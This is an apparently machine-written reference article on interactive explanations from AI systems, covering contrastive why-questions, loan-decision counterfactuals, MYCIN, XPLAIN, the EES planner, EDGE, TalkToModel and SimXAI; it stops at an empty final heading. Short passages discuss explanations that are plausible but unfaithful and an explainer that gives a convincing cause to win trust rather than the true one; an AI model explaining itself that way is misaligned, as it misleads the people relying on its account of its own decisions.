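# Interactive explanations from AI systems: elaborating on request, correcting and improving

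## What makes an explanation interactive

An interactive explanation continues over several turns, and the listener's questions and reactions shape what comes next. A one-shot explanation, such as a bank's refusal letter, is given once, in one form, and the listener cannot question it. If the customer then goes to the branch to discuss the refusal, that conversation is interactive. AI researchers have tried to build systems capable of such conversations since the 1980s, first for expert systems (programs that gave advice from hand-written rules) and more recently for language models and the statistical models behind decisions such as credit scores. The explainer gives the explanation, and the listener, whom many papers call the "explainee", receives it.

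### Why this rather than that

Much of the research defines an explanation narrowly, as an answer to a why-question. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopted this definition after surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. His first finding was that why-questions are usually contrastive. People who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened rather than something else, often what they had expected. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

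People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they are comparing it with, but the right answer depends on it. If someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "because she was hot" helps if they expected her to leave the door shut. It doesn't help if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice. Once the foil is clear, explaining is easier because only the difference between the two cases needs explaining. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", whereas a full account of why the animal counts as a beetle would also have to cover its eyes and wings. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, doubt that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask out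 of curiosity how a fact came about, and then want the whole chain of causes.

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on what the listener can do afterwards. Miller adopts the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations because they want a stable picture of a thing that lets them predict and control it. Repeating the explanation back is therefore weak evidence of understanding. The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a harder test, in which the listener must answer questions the explainer never covered.

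### A refused loan and three listeners

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the bank gives everyone concerned the same explanation: "had you earned twice as much, your loan application would have been successful." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), the source of the example sentence, names three parties with a stake in such a decision: the person it is about, the people who operate the system and the engineers who built it.

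The bank's explanation may be true, but it doesn't help the applicant, the loan officer or the engineer. The applicant cannot double her salary, so she wants to know whether another change, such as a smaller loan, would have led to approval. The loan officer wants to know why the model refused her but approved a man with the same salary. The engineer wants to know why the model refused her application when it approved an identical one before last month's update. All three are asking why the model refused, but each compares the refusal with a different alternative, or foil: the applicant with another outcome for herself, the officer with another person's result, and the engineer with the result at an earlier date.

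Feature attribution, another type of one-shot explanation, would fail differently. It assigns each input of a model a share in one of its predictions. For example, low income might have taken 30 points off this applicant's score and a long credit history added 10. (SHAP is a common method of this type.) The loan officer could compare two such lists, but the applicant might come away with a false belief. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a reader who correctly sees which inputs mattered most and then wrongly concludes that she should increase one that counted against her. In the paper's interviews with nine people about a simulated application for a higher credit-card limit, participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the information they wanted, but when it didn't, they often made up an answer from their own assumptions about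 how the explanation worked. The sample is small, but the mistake is worrying for anyone who relies on one-shot explanations, because people who don't notice missing information have no reason to complain about it.

There are two reasons to doubt that a longer letter from the bank would be enough. First, *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) points out that an explainer cannot feasibly anticipate every question. The paper is about explaining data to an audience, not about a system explaining its own decisions, but the point applies to both. Second, extra information can make an explanation less effective. Miller reports experiments in which Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made predictions less extreme in both groups. The effect vanished in a later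 experiment in which participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. Listeners evidently assume that whatever an explainer mentions must matter, so a letter that answers everyone's questions weakens the answer to each.

Sokol and Flach let the listener steer instead. Their prototype, Glass-Box, takes spoken or typed questions about credit decisions:

- "Why?" produces the shortest available counterfactual.
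- "Why despite?", followed by a feature such as income, produces a counterfactual that leaves that feature alone, which is what the applicant needed.
- "Why given?" does the reverse and builds the counterfactual around a feature the listener picks.
- "What if?" lets the listener propose a change and learn what the model would then decide.
- "Is the decision fair?" sets off a search for a counterfactual that turns on a protected attribute such as age or gender.

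That list does not cover the engineer's comparison of two versions of the model. The design does, however, illustrate Sokol and Flach's distinction between interactive tools and interactive explanations. Many tools let a user click through charts or choose among explanation methods, but Sokol and Flach call an explanation "truly interactive" only if the listener can change its content. Their evidence that this works is informal: they showed Glass-Box at an AI conference in 2018 and at a public research festival, and collected reactions. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for refining explanations by adding and withdrawing constraints, reports that few explanation methods are interactive at all even now, although it cites interviews in which practitioners preferred interactive explanations to static ones.

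### Explanation as conversation

The case for interactivity is older than these tools, and Miller draws it from the social sciences. He builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who split explaining into two stages: the explainer works out what caused an event, then conveys it to somebody to close a gap in that person's knowledge. Hilton argued that the second stage is a conversation and must follow the ordinary rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four maxims: say only what you believe and have evidence for, say as much as the exchange requires and no more, be relevant, and be clear. An explainer needs some idea of what the listener already knows to judge what is relevant and how much to say. She also has to keep track of what she has said. The listener may reject a claim and demand support for it, which turns the explanation into an argument. Miller concludes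 that an artificial agent that can truly explain itself will have to do so interactively in many settings. The interaction can happen without words, as when a listener asks by clicking on part of a picture and the system answers by highlighting another part.

Some of the support comes from an experiment in which Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George himself, while others believed the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Both groups picked out a cause they thought their partner had not heard, so they explained the same event differently. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues add that choosing what to leave out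 is critical. A listener who is told something she already understands may suspect that she has misunderstood it.

All of this concerns people explaining things to people. Miller extends it to machines with an argument from de Graaf and Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the sort of explanation they would get from a person. This is a reasonable starting point for design, but it does not show that people understand more when a machine lets them ask questions. Miller also noticed that recent work on explainable AI had dealt with conversation less than research in the early 1990s had. He guessed that this was because a program made of explicit rules and goals is easier to explain through dialogue than a neural network is.

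### Explaining a subject and explaining an output

People can ask an AI system why-questions about two different things. The first is a subject, as when a nursing student asks a chatbot why nurses turn stroke patients every two hours. A nursing lecture from Lecturio, an online medical-education company, contains the kind of answer she needs: stroke patients move less than they did before the stroke, so their skin breaks down more easily, and a nurse should leave patients who cannot turn themselves in one position for no more than two hours. The student can check that answer against a textbook or with her supervisor, and whether it is right does not depend on how the chatbot arrived at it.

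A system can also explain its own output, such as the refusal of a loan, and a textbook can't show whether that explanation is correct. Suppose a bank's model gave most weight to the applicant's postcode, but the system attributes the refusal to her low income. That explanation is wrong because income did not produce the refusal, even though her income is low and low income is a sensible reason to refuse credit.

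Researchers describe this failure using the terms faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation of a system's output matches what produced that output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a listener, whether or not it is faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) notes that a plausible explanation may merely sound reasonable. The story about income is plausible but unfaithful. The applicant might well find "The decision depended mostly on your postcode" absurd, even though it would be faithful. Miller similarly distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

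Only explanations of a system's own output raise the question of faithfulness. An account of why skin breaks down can be false, out of date or pitched at the wrong level, but it cannot misdescribe the chatbot's workings because it makes no claim about them. A follow-up question can shift the conversation from one kind of explanation to the other. If the student asks "Why did you tell me two hours and not three?", she may want to know more about nursing, or she may want to know where the chatbot got its figure. The distinction also matters for reading the older literature. Miller notes that the best-known interactive explanation systems of the early 1990s served applications such as tutoring, and were not examples of AI explaining itself. He thinks that many of their lessons generalise. Those lessons do not include a way to check whether a neural network's account of itself is faithful.

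For a simple model, it is easy to check whether an explanation matches the decision process. Glass-Box explains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, and derives its explanations from the same tree that makes the decision, so the two always match. With language models, nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary by task and by model, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers still disagree about how faithful language models' explanations of their own answers are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls them "questionably faithful" and considers the existing tests unsuitable for them, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help other models predict what the explaining model will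 do.

An interactive explanation can still mislead the listener. Miller points out that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust may do better to give a convincing cause than the true one. A system that revises its explanation after each objection could make it steadily more plausible without making it any more faithful.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

Writers on explanation use "reactive" inconsistently. In current research on interface design, it concerns who takes the initiative. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) contrasts reactive systems with proactive ones, which anticipate what users need and act without explicit instructions. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on self-driving cars, applies the same contrast to explanations. A car explains proactively if it displays "Yielding to pedestrians!" while it waits, and reactively if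 it explains an abrupt stop only after a passenger asks.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, described a "reactive" system that could clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood and answer follow-up questions in light of the dialogue so far. The expert systems of the time could do neither. To respond to the user's feedback, the reactive system consulted a record of what each explanation was meant to convey, how it conveyed it, and what assumptions it relied on.

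In this reference, a reactive explanation is almost the opposite of an interactive one. It is text that a system produces in answer to the latest prompt, with nothing underlying it that would also constrain the next answer. Suppose the loan applicant asks such a system why it refused her, and it says her income was too low. She asks whether a higher income would have helped, and it replies that her debts ruled her out regardless. Either answer would satisfy her on its own, but the two contradict each other, and nothing in the system prevented that.

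Explanatory capacity is the standing ability to answer an open range of connected questions about one thing correctly and consistently, using knowledge that also guides what the system does. "Explanatory capacity" and "reactive explanation" are working terms defined for this reference, not established ones. The last condition in the definition is the hardest to meet. If a system with this capacity tells the applicant that her income mattered, then income also affects the score, and if she submitted a different figure, the decision would respond as the explanation led her to expect. The condition also applies when a system explains a subject rather than its own decision. A care-planning system that explains the two-hour rule by a patient's immobility should draw up a different schedule for a patient who can turn over unaided.

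Neither definition depends on who speaks first. A system that stays silent until somebody asks may still have explanatory capacity, and a car may volunteer a message about pedestrians that is unrelated to why it stopped.

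## How a system keeps a record of what it explained

To answer follow-up questions, a system can use records of how it reached its conclusions and how it explained them. The expert systems of the 1970s recorded their reasoning in detail but almost nothing about their explanations.

### What MYCIN did with "why?"

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules. It started with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and worked backwards to the rules that could meet that goal and the facts those rules required. When it lacked a fact, it asked the doctor, who could type WHY instead of answering.

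MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging aid. The system's builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe first added a RULE command, which displayed the rule behind the current question in the programming language Lisp. The team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and gave MYCIN a "history tree", which stored each goal, how the program pursued it and why any rule failed.

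*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category and displays the rule it is using. The rule's three conditions on the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen already hold. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule provides strong evidence for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up the reasoning tree, and MYCIN explains that it needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also move down the tree with HOW. When she asks how MYCIN determined the stain result, it replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

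These answers match the program's reasoning, but WHY had only one meaning. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN translated it as a request for the rule that contains the current goal and for the higher goal that the rule serves. A doctor might instead want to know why the place of infection has any bearing on the type of bacteria. Davis himself pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other readings of the question. Users also had to set the level of detail themselves. To get a summary of several rules at once, they had to type a number after WHY, and *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* reports that they seldom did.

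MYCIN's builders later went through questions that the program had answered badly. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what data the program had about the patient and what the two had already discussed. The builders wrote that MYCIN had "no sense of dialogue", so the user had to spell out every question in full. The history tree didn't help because it held goals and rules, not explanations. Repeating WHY took the doctor one link up the chain, regardless of what the previous answer had left unclear.

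*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989), a review of the field, lists further faults in explanations of this type. The explanations followed the layout of the knowledge base, which often made them hard to understand, and they reported a deduction twice if the program had made it twice. They also gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview. Gilbert thought such traces useful mainly to engineers debugging the system, because understanding them requires already knowing the rules.

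### The knowledge behind a rule

In the spring of 1979, William Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug, and to ask questions aloud as they used it. He answered the questions himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that the program could have answered some of them, such as how it calculated a particular figure. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, which it could not have explained. Swartout told the user that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

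The program produced its explanations by translating its own code into English. This kept the explanations consistent with the code, which is hard to guarantee with "canned text", answers that a programmer writes in advance and may forget to update. But the code contained only what the program needed to run. The program could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but it could not explain why high calcium called for a smaller dose. The programmer had known the reason but did not need to include it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

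His solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advisor and records how it did so. XPLAIN starts from an abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and refines it into more and more specific steps, using a model of causes and effects in the body and general principles of treatment. One principle is that the doctor should give less of a drug if something in the patient can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. XPLAIN compares this principle with its causal model and finds that it applies to low potassium and high calcium, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat, as can too much digitalis. It then writes a check for each condition and stores the derivation as a "refinement structure".

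When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the user types "why?", XPLAIN traces the question back through this structure to the principle and the causal facts. It can then explain the danger that low potassium and digitalis share, and why the advisor would cut the dose. If the user asks "why?" again when the advisor next requests the calcium level, XPLAIN uses a slight record of its earlier explanation to give a shorter answer. It leaves out the causal links it has already explained and points out that the case resembles low potassium.

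The method required the automatic programmer to do a lot. Swartout set aside several hard problems, including how to choose between different ways of writing the same program and how to recover from a dead end. XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the old advisor, but not all of it. Still, his result made it difficult to treat explanation as a matter of better phrasing, because rewording a rule cannot supply the reason for it if that reason appears nowhere in the system.

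### Planning an explanation and storing the plan

The Explainable Expert Systems project (EES), at the University of Southern California, adopted the idea of deriving an expert system from general principles and saving the derivation, which it called the design history. Johanna Moore, Swartout and Cécile Paris then applied the same idea to explanations. Their planner, on which Moore and Swartout's "reactive" system is based, designs each explanation to meet a purpose and stores the design. Paris traces the process from start to finish in the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*.

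Planning begins with a discourse goal, which describes the state the explanation should bring about, such as the user knowing what a term means. The expert system posts a discourse goal when it needs to recommend something or ask for information. When the user asks a question, a component called the query analyser interprets it and posts a goal for the answer.

The planner then searches a library of explanation strategies, or plan operators, for those that can achieve the goal. Each operator specifies the effect it can produce and the constraints under which it applies. The constraints may refer to the expert system's knowledge, the user model, the dialogue so far or the plan under construction. Every operator has a nucleus, the subgoal most essential to its effect, and may have satellites, which are supporting subgoals. For instance, the operator for getting a user to do something has a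 recommendation as its nucleus. Its two optional satellites are to persuade the user and to make sure she is able to do it.

Several operators often fit the same goal. The planner chooses between them based on what the user knows, what the conversation has covered, how specific each operator is and whether it would require an assumption about the user. For example, the planner can explain a concept by analogy only if the user already knows a similar concept or the dialogue has mentioned one (Moore and Paris, 1991, *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*).

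The chosen operator posts its own subgoals, and the planner refines these in the same way until it reaches speech acts, such as informing the user or recommending an action. If a speech act contains a term that the user does not know, according to the user model, the planner adds a subgoal to explain it. A separate program, Penman, turns the speech acts into English sentences.

The planner stores the text plan, a tree that connects the original goal to each clause of the finished text and labels how the parts relate, for example that one passage motivates or elaborates on another. The plan also contains the assumptions the planner made about the user and the other strategies it could have used. After a sentence has appeared on the screen, the system can look up why the sentence is there and which other strategies were available. Gilbert mentions a smaller benefit, which is that the plan helps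 the program decide when a pronoun is clear. A program that explains an electronic gate can safely call the gate "it" until the plan moves on to a transistor inside the gate, when it has to name the gate again.

### Four questions about one line of Lisp

The project's standard example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, or PEA, which helps people improve the style of Common Lisp programs. The user submits a program and chooses what to improve. In Paris's sample dialogue, the user chooses maintainability, and PEA recommends replacing the instruction "(setq x 1)" with "(setf x 1)".

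Both instructions store the value 1 under the name x. SETQ can store a value only under a plain name, whereas SETF can also store one in other places, such as half of a pair of values. EES had derived the recommendation from the goal of making the program easier to maintain. It had no ready-made plan for applying "transformations that enhance maintainability", so it searched for an equivalent goal. It divided changes into those that one can judge from a single expression and those that require looking at several parts of the program. It then used its definition of a maintainability-enhancing change, which is one that replaces a construct with one of more general use. The switch from SETQ to SETF meets that definition, and the design history contains every step.

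PEA's first message contains only the recommendation, because the planner leaves the optional satellites for later. When the user types "Why?", the query analyser posts the goal of persuading her. One operator for this purpose motivates an action by citing a goal that the action serves, provided the user shares that goal. The design history supplies six candidates, from applying this particular replacement to improving the program in general. The user evidently wants to improve her program, since she is using PEA, and she has said that she cares about maintainability. The planner chooses maintainability because the operator is set to favour the most specific shared goal, which avoids explaining reasoning she already knows. The other four goals remain possible because the user model may be incomplete, but the planner would mark any of them it used as an assumption.

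PEA therefore answers that it is trying to make the program more maintainable by applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that replacing SETQ with SETF is one of them. This answer is nearly circular, and the user asks "Why?" again.

Her second question has at least three possible meanings. She may be asking why PEA has the goal of making the program more maintainable, why it uses this class of transformations to do so, or why the change from SETQ to SETF belongs to that class. MYCIN would have gone up to the next goal and explained why maintainability matters. Paris argues that most people would take the question to be about the last thing they heard. In the stored text plan, the final clause of the answer classifies the change from SETQ to SETF as a transformation that enhances maintainability. The planner treats that clause as the current focus and posts a goal to justify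 it.

The planner uses the text plan to identify which question to answer, but the answer comes from the design history, where EES had replaced "enhances maintainability" with "is more general in use". PEA explains the definition and adds that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized-variable" while SETQ works only for a "simple-variable". PEA needs both records because the design history alone doesn't indicate that the user wants this answer.

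The user now asks what a generalized variable is. PEA answers with a definition from its model of Lisp: simple variables are storage locations that symbols name, and generalized variables are storage locations that any accessor function can name. The definition is correct but does not help her, so she types "Huh?"

That reply isn't a question and doesn't identify what she failed to understand. The planner looks up the last text plan, in which the goal was for her to know the concept and the strategy was to define it. Repeating the definition would be pointless, so the planner keeps the goal and chooses another strategy. PEA gives examples, the "car" and "cdr" of a "cons" (Lisp's names for the two halves of a pair). Such feedback partly makes up for a poor user model.

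The same planner can also produce most of this explanation at once. Moore and Paris show a version in which PEA gives the recommendation, contrasts SETQ with SETF and defines a generalized variable before the user has asked anything. PEA's knowledge base holds many differences between the two instructions, and the planner selects the one relevant to maintainability. It adds the definition because the user model lists the term as unknown. The text looks like a one-shot explanation, but the system stores the plan, so the user can still question any part of the text.

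Paris reports that the system actually produced the examples in the report. They show that the mechanism works on this dialogue, but not that it helps people in general. Cawsey, reviewing Moore's 1995 book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, found the general approach well argued but thought some details of the text plans were ad hoc. She also noted that the book did not discuss any evaluation of the system. In her view, Moore presumed that explanations that adapt to the user must be more effective, a weakness she admitted sharing with most researchers in the field.

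### Nine requirements

Moore and Paris drew on studies of how people explain things, and on their experience of building EES, to list what the explanation component of an expert system should provide:

- Fidelity: explanations accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, which means generating them from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems.
- Knowledge from multiple sources: the component can draw on definitions, facts about the subject, problem-solving methods and a history of what the system did.
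- Naturalness: explanations follow the patterns of human discourse, and all the explanations in a dialogue fit together.
- Responsiveness: the system answers follow-up questions and offers an alternative when the user is not satisfied.
- Flexibility: it has several strategies for answering the same question.
- Sensitivity: its explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the earlier dialogue.
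- Extensibility: developers can easily add new types of question and new strategies.
- Portability: the strategies work in different subject areas, and users can add special ones for their own.
- Adaptive capabilities: the system changes its strategies and learns new ones from experience with users.

A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others badly. MYCIN's explanations were largely faithful, since they were translations of the rules it was using, but the program was barely responsive. A fluent chatbot may be responsive but give explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers.

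Paris claims that EES guarantees accurate explanations because it always generates them from the underlying knowledge. But this ensures only that the reason PEA gives for preferring SETF is the one in its knowledge base, which may contain mistakes about good programming. Paris acknowledges that some readers will deny that SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that this is exactly when they need to see the reasoning. A user who learns that PEA equates maintainability with generality can reject that premise.

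Moore and Paris had some evidence of portability. Developers had used EES to build systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and that helped doctors treat cardiac patients. Many operators carried over between these subjects, including those for defining terms and justifying actions. Moore and Paris claimed only "some types" of sensitivity, and they describe no mechanism in EES for learning new strategies.

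### Explanations that the user can interrupt

In the SETQ dialogue, PEA finishes each message before the user reacts. This works for messages of two or three sentences, but some subjects need a longer explanation, and a listener who gets confused near the start may learn nothing from the rest. Alison Cawsey studied this problem using explanations of electronic circuits. Her doctoral thesis, *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (Cawsey, 1989), presents a model that covers what to tell a novice and how to manage the conversation.

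Cawsey began with transcripts of people explaining circuits. Carberry notes in a review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction* that the content was much the same whether or not the listener could respond. This suggested that a program could choose content as earlier text planners had and handle the interaction separately. Cawsey (1991) calls these two levels content planning and dialogue planning in *Generating Interactive Explanations*.

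The content rules of Cawsey's system, EDGE, break an explanation into parts. To explain a component, the system might describe it, explain how it behaves and then summarise. It could describe the component by its type, function and parts, or by analogy with something familiar. A rule may also call for background information, which EDGE leaves out if the user already has it. The dialogue rules govern the exchange, including when to mark a change of topic or comment on what is coming next. Cawsey based them on a model of classroom talk, which she had to extend to cover other things human explainers did, such as checking whether a listener knew a concept before deciding how to explain it.

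EDGE plans part of an explanation, presents it, and then plans the next part. If the user interrupts an explanation of a circuit to ask what a transistor does, EDGE can answer and then return to the circuit, because its plan still contains the goals it has not yet met. The interruption also shows that the user knows less than the user model assumed, so EDGE can add background to the remaining parts. If an explanation fails, EDGE can withdraw an assumption about what the user knew or try a different content rule.

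Moore and Paris describe a disagreement between researchers who wanted a system to plan and revise a whole explanation before presenting any of it, and others, including Cawsey and Moore, who preferred the system to alternate between planning and speaking. A system that revises first can improve the explanation as a whole, for example by removing repetition or choosing one analogy that works throughout. But it gets no feedback while doing this, and much of the work may be useless if the user then says "I don't know what a transistor is". A system that plans piece by piece can adapt at once, though it may already have given an opening that does not suit the rest of the explanation. Moore and Paris left the choice to future experiments.

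Cawsey tested EDGE with users, who asked it to explain four circuits and then filled in a questionnaire. According to Carberry, the test was meant mainly to find ways of improving the system, not to establish whether the underlying approach was sound. Users chose their questions from menus, EDGE produced its sentences from templates, and the system limited how far users could steer the explanation.

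### What a context window keeps

PEA and EDGE could reason about their explanations only because people had written the facts, goals and strategies into them by hand. That work is one reason the examples in this research come from such narrow subjects. A language model can discuss Lisp, circuits and digitalis in one conversation without a library of plan operators. Its record of that conversation is also very different from a text plan.

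A language model produces its next words from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. In a chat, this normally includes the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies, so the window keeps the exact wording of both sides, which is far more than MYCIN kept. If the model has just defined a generalized variable and the user types "Huh?", the model can infer from the text, without a text plan, that the definition failed and that an example might work better.

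A text plan can record assumptions and rejected strategies that are hard to recover from the words alone. PEA's definition contains the term "accessor function". If the planner left the term unexplained because it assumed the user knew it, the text plan includes that assumption, and the planner can reconsider it after the "Huh?". A language model that gave the same definition would have only the sentence, which doesn't show whether the term went unexplained because of a judgement about this user or because definitions of generalized variables usually include it. Rejected strategies are even harder to recover, because a transcript contains only the definition, while the text plan can show that an analogy was also available.

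A language model may still represent something like a goal, or a guess about the listener, in its internal activity while it writes, and later replies may draw on this, but the design does not require the model to store them. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this text may mention an answer's purpose and alternatives. The text helps with the next question only if the developer leaves it in the context window and it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

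Developers could instead have a model write down its goal, assumptions and alternatives after each reply, and put these notes back into the context window. The notes would resemble a text plan but would constrain the next answer less. The EES planner follows a fixed procedure that checks the stored plan when a user asks a vague question, whereas a language model processes its notes as more text and may contradict them.

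A context window has a limited size, so in a long enough conversation the system has to drop or summarise earlier messages. Moore and Paris asked in 1991 whether a system could remove things from its dialogue history, and if so, what and when. With a text plan, a developer could discard the wording of an old explanation and keep its purpose and its assumptions about the user. A program that summarises a chat has to infer the purpose and assumptions from the wording before deleting it.

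## How a follow-up question is interpreted and answered

PEA answered questions about its own advice. A conversational system can also explain a separate predictive model, such as one that estimates whether a patient has diabetes or a borrower will repay. The model cannot converse, so the system has to interpret the listener's question, run a suitable computation on the model and put the result into words. Follow-up questions are harder to interpret because part of their meaning comes from earlier turns.

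### What a listener may ask next

The case for follow-up questions in Weld and Bansal (2018), *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, begins with a problem of simplification. A complete account of a large neural network's prediction would be too complex to understand, but any simpler account leaves something out, and the listener cannot tell whether the missing part matters. Their remedy is to let her keep probing until she is satisfied. They wanted systems to support several kinds of follow-up:

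- **A different contrast.** The listener changes the foil: "Sure, but why didn't you predict class C?"
- **More detail.** She asks for a more complex explanation, perhaps for a narrower region of cases, such as women over 50.
- **The grounds for a decision.** The system shows her the training examples that most influenced it.
- **Sensitivity.** She asks for the smallest change that would alter the output.
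- **A different vocabulary.** She adds a feature to the explanation or removes one.
- **A changed input.** She edits the case and sees how the prediction and the explanation respond. A driver might do this to contest a prediction that counts an overturned conviction against him.
- **A change to the model.** She corrects a wrong label or supplies new training examples.

Most of these follow-up questions require a new computation. Weld and Bansal imagine a user who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "fish". The explanation makes her suspect that the classifier relied on the background, so she asks for the training images that influenced it and finds sea anemones in them. She then removes the background from her photograph and submits it again. Rewording the original explanation would not have settled her doubt. Weld and Bansal thought a graphical interface would probably suit this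 dialogue better than typed text.

*Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) classifies follow-ups by whether the new explanation complements, replaces or validates the old one. In the paper's sample dialogue, a rejected loan applicant receives a counterfactual and validates it by looking at similar applications. The paper also suggests validating a feature attribution by running a second attribution algorithm. Two algorithms can agree and both misdescribe the model, however, so their agreement is limited evidence that the attribution is correct.

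### Translating the question into a query

TalkToModel answers questions about models that make predictions from tables of data (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces TalkToModel's design to GUS, a dialogue program from 1977. In such systems, one component identifies what the user wants, another manages the dialogue and a third fills in a response template.

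In TalkToModel, a language model translates each question into a formal language that resembles SQL, the standard database query language. For example, a user might ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The query filters the patients by age, gets predictions, changes the BMI values and gets predictions again. Another component runs the query, and the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. A template turns the figures into a reply. If a question calls for an explanation method, the system tries many and selects those that match the diabetes model most accurately.

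The language has one operation that retrieves the most recent filters and another that retrieves the most recent operation that isn't a filter. These let the system interpret a follow-up question such as "What if they were twenty years older?" by reusing the group from the previous question.

While the language model writes a query, TalkToModel blocks any continuation that would break the formal grammar, so every query is grammatical but may still not match the question. Slack and colleagues tested the translator on 536 questions about three datasets. Their best version produced exactly the right query for 63.5% to 76.8% of questions, depending on the dataset. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training data, the figure fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%.

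In the user study, healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. More than 80% of each group found the conversation easier. About 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the students. Slack and colleagues tested earlier language models, which had at most six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and needed separate training data for every new dataset.

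Nguyen and colleagues give an example of TalkToModel misinterpreting a follow-up question. A user asks what the prediction would be if a patient's glucose were 50, and TalkToModel replies that diabetes is still unlikely. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. The model may well predict diabetes for such a patient, but the user was asking about glucose. Because the response template includes both values, an attentive user can spot the mistake, which a bare "Yes, that would change the prediction" would have hidden.

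Two systems from 2023 failed more openly. InterroLang, which explains language-processing models, gave a prediction for one case, but when asked to change the case to get a different prediction, it replied that this was probably outside its expertise. XAgent, which relied on a fixed dialogue manager and a bank of hand-picked phrases, told a user he would not get a loan, then failed to understand "Why?" PEA could resolve that kind of question from its text plan. Nguyen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on these two systems, chose the examples because they were failures, so the examples do not show how often such failures occur.

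### How SimXAI answers

SimXAI leaves the explanation methods as they are and replaces the rest of the pipeline with one language model that can call functions, meaning that it can ask other software to run a named computation. The model has eight billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not train it further for this task. They gave it descriptions of 11 functions, based on questions that practitioners had raised in interviews:

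- One function returns the prediction for a case.
- Two explain the model's general behaviour and a particular prediction.
- Four deal with alternatives: why the model did not give an expected result, how to get a different result, which changes would preserve the current result, and what would happen if the input changed.
- Four give information about the model's performance, its data, the model itself and the meaning of its outputs.

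These cover Weld and Bansal's different contrast, sensitivity and changed input. None of them retrieves influential training examples or changes the model, although developers can add functions. SimXAI's procedure for answering a question is as follows:

1. The language model reads the question and the dialogue so far, and decides whether it needs a function. If it doesn't, it answers from its own knowledge and stops.
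2. It chooses a function.
3. It fills in the function's arguments, which are the values the function needs, from the question and the dialogue.
4. If a required argument is missing, it searches the earlier dialogue for it.
5. If the search fails, it asks the user and adds the reply to the dialogue. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has everything the function requires.
6. It runs the function.
7. It writes an answer using the question, the dialogue and the function's output.

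A mistake in step 1 can be serious. The language model can safely define a technical term from its own knowledge, but if it answers "Why did you refuse my loan?" the same way, it may give a common reason for refusing loans that played no part in this decision.

### "And if it were higher?"

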